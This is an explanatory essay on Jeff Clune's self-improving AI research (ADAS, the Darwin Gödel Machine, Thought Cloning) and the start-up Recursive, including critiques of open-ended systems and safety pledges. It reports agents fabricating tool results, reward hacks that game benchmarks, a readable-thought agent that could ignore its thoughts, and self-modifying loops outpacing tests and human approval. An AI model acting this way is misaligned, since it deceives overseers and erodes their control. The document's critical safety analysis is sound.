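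### Agents that rewrite agents

The AI Scientist runs experiments on small neural networks, and its discoveries don't improve the system itself. Clune's group studied self-improvement in separate work on agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code that directs it, such as its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps.

People usually write an agent's code by hand, but in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune, a language model writes it. This "meta agent" looks through an archive of earlier agents, describes an idea for a new one and programs it. It checks twice that the design is new and corrects errors up to five times. The system then tests the new agent on a set of tasks and adds it to the archive. The meta agent itself never changes, even if its designs improve.

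The Darwin Gödel Machine removes that restriction. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They assumed that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at improving itself, because its own code is software.

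A cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, which at first contains a single simple agent. The chance of being chosen is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Good agents therefore have a large advantage, but it wears off. Once the better agent has ten working offspring, the weaker one, if it still has none, is slightly more likely to be chosen.

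A separate language model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, such as a better tool for editing files. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it looks like one of the best. Any agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

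After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. The best open agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers scored 51% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were ones a human engineer might have thought of, such as viewing and editing parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

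Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (smaller set of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, as transfers between courses had in POET. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that followed. In the full run, the winner's ancestors included two agents that were worse than their parents, which a search that kept only improvements would have discarded.

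The main evidence for self-improvement itself is the comparison with a version without it, in which the first agent made all the changes. The comparison suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with about 33% in that version. But a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while that version and the one without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the systems were not compared at equal spending.

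It is also less clear than the team suggests how far the gains carry over to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent's code solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent's code solved 19%. In a similar test on Polyglot, the gain was only about one percentage point with each of two other models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is also some way short of the runaway process that Clune described in 2019. It cannot alter the language model inside the agent, which generates most of its reasoning, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The team mentions both as possible future work. Hyperagents, a later system that Clune co-wrote, lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Other groups have also built on the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a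 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search by the performance of whole family lines of agents.

All these scores are now out of date, and by late 2026 AI agents were doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies.

### Precautions and safety tools

The precautions improved after The AI Scientist. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits, let them change only their own code, and recorded every change so that people could trace its origin. They found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also list human oversight as a precaution, which meant that people watched the run and could inspect it. No person approved a change before the system tested it and put it in the archive.

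The team also tried using self-improvement to fix a safety problem. Agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool and reported made-up results, so the team set the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop this. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and had actually reduced the problem. But systems in this line of research sometimes scored well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which makes any safety score they optimise harder to trust.

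Clune's group has also worked on tools with a more direct use in safety. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Hu and Clune trained an agent to imitate thoughts as well as actions. They used a simple simulated grid world and training thoughts generated by a program, and proposed later training on records of real people thinking as they act. One part of the agent uses the situation and its earlier thoughts to write a new thought in ordinary language. Another part uses that thought and the situation to choose an action. An observer can read the plan and, if it looks dangerous, stop the agent before it acts. This works only if the thought guides the action. The part that acts also receives information about the situation directly, so it could in principle learn to ignore the thought.

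In Automated Capability Discovery (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune used AI models to explore what AI models can do. This is relevant to the if-then commitments in the Science paper because a company has to notice a dangerous ability before it can respond. A wide automatic search may find abilities that human testers would not think to look for.

### The argument that open-ended AI outruns its tests

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended AI has dangers of its own, and cite The AI Scientist as an example of such a system. They begin with a definition. Suppose an observer has seen everything a system produced up to time t, and let L be the observer's error in predicting a later product A. The system counts as producing novelty if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* at which the expected error is larger:

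E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)],

where M_t is the observer's understanding at time t. An observer who stops learning will therefore always meet something harder to predict further on. From this, Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can check in advance whether everything an open-ended system will produce is safe.

The conclusion follows for checks that people make once, at the start. But the definition also requires that an observer who has seen more of the system's history can better predict its later products. This gives a reason to think continual testing would help, and Sheth and colleagues do call for oversight that adapts as the system changes. Unpredictable products also aren't always dangerous. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system for scientific discovery that comes up with a recipe for a new virus, but the danger there comes as much from the subject as from the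 novelty.

They also argue that safety, speed and novelty compete, so a system can't have all three in full. Drug discovery, for example, would have to go slowly enough for people to check each result. The claim is plausible, though they support it with examples rather than measurements. It is awkward for Clune's programme, whose main attraction is that it might produce a lot of novelty quickly.

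Some of the criticism from Sheth and colleagues doesn't fit the Darwin Gödel Machine well, because they are mainly concerned with systems that have no explicit goal and it pursues a benchmark score. Their point about tests going out of date applies much better. Each generation has different code, so an agent that passes a safety test may have descendants that would fail it.

Zhang and colleagues cite the critique and accept that repeated self-modification could make agents too complicated for people to understand or control. They argue that their experiments were safe because they used sandboxes and the models of the time were limited. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but models improve, and the team expected better ones to make the method more powerful. They concede that scaled-up versions of the method could be unsafe.

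These projects give some support to Clune's argument that working on dangerous technology early lets researchers find its failures while the systems are weak. The AI Scientist's runaway programs did little harm, and the team published what happened. But both teams released their code, which makes it easier for others to build stronger versions. Yamada and colleagues list several other groups that were automating research by early 2025, including one at Google, which fits Clune's claim that somebody would do this anyway. But most of those systems came after The AI Scientist, so they can't show how soon others would have automated research without him.

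## Co-founding a company for self-improving AI, 2026

Clune's CV dates the founding of Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, to January 2026. The company launched publicly on 13 May with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported that Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company. Clune is one of his seven co-founders, along with Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Yuandong Tian, formerly of Meta. At launch, the company had fewer than 30 staff and no product. Four of the staff had written the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

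### A plan close to the 2019 paper

Recursive uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that does research on AI and uses the results to get better at that research. On its home page, the company makes much the same case as Clune did in his 2019 paper, citing the evolution of human intelligence and the steady replacement of hand-designed methods by learned ones. It concludes that self-improving AI driven by open-ended algorithms will be "the fastest path to superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability.

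On launch day, Clune wrote on X that, as he had argued in 2019, this would "likely be the fastest path". The claim was more tentative in the 2019 paper, and the home page omits the word "likely".

The first goal, according to GV, is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that works on the science of AI. (The Next Web printed "50,000 doctors", which could be misread as physicians.) Other sciences come later. The biggest departure from Clune's 2019 proposal is the starting point. His AI-GA was to start simple and learn nearly everything for itself, whereas Recursive starts with language models that can already program. "AI is code, and AI can code", Socher said in a July 2026 press release from Amazon.

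### The first results

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published on 11 June 2026, describes a system that works towards a target set by people. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to pick the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The AI Scientist worked in a similar way, but its goal was to produce a paper rather than to beat a score.

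One target was to train a small language model for five minutes on a single graphics chip (GPU) so that it predicts unseen text as well as possible. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had published the set-up, and several dozen volunteers with hundreds of AI agents had been improving on his result together. Their best solution scored 0.9372 after Recursive's team removed some minor reward hacks, which are tricks that raise a score without doing the task better. Recursive's system reached 0.9109, and its solution matched the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the volunteers' solution did.

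The team also started the system from a deliberately plain model that scored 1.059. The system improved the score to 0.9344, just ahead of the volunteers. Recursive concedes that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the volunteers' techniques independently, because its language models may already have learned them.

The second target was the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, just under 3%. The third was a set of 235 GPU kernels, the short programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, where a score of 1 is the estimated best the hardware could do. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, closing about 18% of the gap to 1.

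People chose these targets, which suit a machine because the scores are clear, feedback comes quickly, results vary little from run to run, and cheating is fairly easy to catch. People also moved the winning five-minute solution to a newer chip to make the comparison fair.

The system was not improving itself in any strong sense, because a language model trained for five minutes on one chip is far too weak to propose the next round of experiments. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a July talk with the same title as the article, Socher (2026) distinguished systems that really improve themselves from short optimisation runs of this kind. The run is also open to Clune's 2019 objection that nobody could reach general AI by rewarding progress towards a fixed score.

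Inventing a new method is harder than improving a score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading AI models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye tested general-purpose models, so Recursive's system might do better.

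### Computing power and a first product

On 28 July Recursive announced a $410 million, multi-year contract to run its research on Amazon's cloud. Socher said in the press release that the system could already "outperform years of human optimization", which it did on the Speedrun by 2.2 seconds.

Recursive's $410m contract with AWS comes to about 63% of the money the company had raised. Dina (2026) reported in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that Recursive called it the smallest such deal it would sign. The company still had about 25 employees, and Socher said it was "less about headcount and more about agent count".

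In October Recursive released its first model, Flint, which writes code and is small enough to run on a good laptop. Anyone may download and adapt it. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a "small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months, and that the research system, now called the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses 2.5 billion of them for each piece of text, which makes it fast. Recursive says Flint is better at agentic coding than every other model of this type with fewer than 50 billion parameters, though it may need more guidance than the larger commercial models.

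The account of Flint's development suggests how people and AI divided the work. The team wanted an architecture that would run faster on local hardware, and the Eureka Machine tried variations on a standard design until it found the final one. After training, it looked for ways to shrink the model. Against common practice, it stored even the output layer at only 4 bits per number, then added a stage in which the shrunken model learned to imitate the full one. The shrunken model scores within 0.7 points of the full model. This is competent engineering that used to need specialists. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, gives the AI most of the credit, but the phrase "people and agents" leaves open how much the people did.

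Earlier that month, 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, had said that no company had yet closed the loop of self-improvement and that Recursive had shown nothing verifiable. The second claim was too harsh, since Recursive had released files from its June runs for others to inspect. But Flint doesn't show that Recursive has closed the loop. Recursive calls it a starting point for a research process that "improves with each model it produces", and to show that, the company would need a second model that was better, or finished sooner, because of Flint.

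### Clune's reasons

In his essay on self-improving AI, Clune responds to people who ask why he does this work given the risks. He tells those who worry about safety, "I am one of you", and gives three reasons for going ahead anyway.

The first is the benefits, which he thinks outweigh the risks. He writes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, produce abundance without further damage to nature, and give everyone a personal education almost free. He acknowledges that society would have to completely rethink how it shares resources. But he doesn't say in the essay how likely a catastrophe is, and readers can't compare the benefits with the risks without some idea of that. Nearly all these benefits would still be available if superintelligence came ten years later. The delay would be terrible for those who died in the meantime, but it might give everyone else a better chance of survival.

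The second reason is inevitability. The argument is much the same as in 2019, with the added claim that the field needs the best people, "especially those who care about AI safety".

The third is that open-ended search can make AI safer. Clune cites Automated Capability Discovery and Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Developers can then train the model to resist them. These tools are useful and are the best evidence that Clune's line of work helps safety at all. But researchers built them without a company devoted to self-improvement. The tools also can't show that they have found every fault, which is the limit on testing that Clune and his co-authors described in Science.

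### The safety pledge and the demands of 2024

On its home page, Recursive promises to "prioritize safety" and to make sure the system "helps humanity flourish". Clune writes in his essay that as the technology becomes more powerful, the company will increase its work on safety and alignment "as needed". Neither the page nor the essay describes a safety team, budget or policy, and no public Recursive document that does was known by early December 2026. The company may have all three internally.

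The Science paper that Clune co-signed in 2024 was much more specific. Its demand that a third of research spending go to safety and ethical use wasn't addressed to start-ups such as Recursive. For Recursive, a third of the original $650 million in funding would be about $217 million. The Amazon contract leaves $240 million of that funding for everything else, including salaries, so Recursive could hardly reach a third unless it spent a good part of its Amazon computing on safety research. It may be doing so, but neither the home page nor the essay gives a figure.

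The paper also recommended that developers make safety cases. Recursive could probably make one for Flint easily, by showing that a small coding model can't do great harm. Making one for the Eureka Machine would be harder, because it would have to cover a process meant to change its own capabilities, and a case that was sound at first might not hold six months later.

Clune's "as needed" is the nearest thing to an if-then commitment, but it doesn't specify which ability would trigger action or what the action would be. In a real one, the company might promise that if the system starts to improve its own research ability without human help, the company will pause until outsiders have reviewed its controls.

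Recursive might also escape the scrutiny that the Science paper recommended for systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, because its $410 million of rented computing is spread over several years. Yet the company is openly trying to build what many of the paper's authors fear. A rule based on the size of the computer doesn't suit a company that hopes to make progress by improving its methods.

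### The dispute over building it

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, expects self-improvement to "compress years of AI development into days". In an announcement from IST, a security think tank, Chaudhry said nobody is quite sure what kind of governance or control would work.

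If each round of self-improvement yields 80% of the gain of the round before, the total gain can never exceed five times that of the first round. There is no such limit if each round yields at least as much as the one before. Recursive's published results don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they don't include a second round.

Salvaggio is sceptical for a different reason, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In an essay about Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, Salvaggio points out that the company had redacted the most useful evidence behind an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work. If people are still choosing the goals and judging the results, "self-improvement" may be an inflated term for better tools. Recursive would then be less dangerous than its critics fear, but also less valuable than its investors hope.

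Others object mainly to leaving the process unattended. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". A company could meet this objection by having people approve each important change. But Socher said in the press release on the Amazon contract that Recursive's advantage will compound "as our research loops run autonomously", so human approval would slow down what the company is selling. Recursive therefore has a commercial reason to do without human checks, which is the pressure the Science paper had warned about.

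The case that others will build self-improving AI anyway is much stronger than it was in 2019. The 虎嗅网 article, from the WeChat account 小饭桌, reported more than $3 billion invested in the field in six months, including $1.1 billion for a company founded by David Silver, a leading developer of the Go program AlphaGo. According to The Next Web, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, which is also Clune's position.

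Recursive has so many rivals that it probably makes little difference to whether anyone builds self-improving AI. It could affect how soon that happens, particularly if it is right about having the fastest path. Having so many rivals also makes it less likely that one careful company will make the outcome safer. To do that, Recursive would have to get ahead and stay careful while ahead, or develop safety methods that its competitors adopt.

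Clune's CV also lists him as a scientific adviser from 2025 to 2026 to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which works on the problem in another way. LawZero is building "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain the world and estimate how likely a claim is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by blocking proposed actions whose estimated chance of causing harm was too high. The CV gives no months for this role, so it may have overlapped with the founding of Recursive. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is inevitable could reasonably choose either job, but the one at LawZero doesn't require making AI improve itself sooner.
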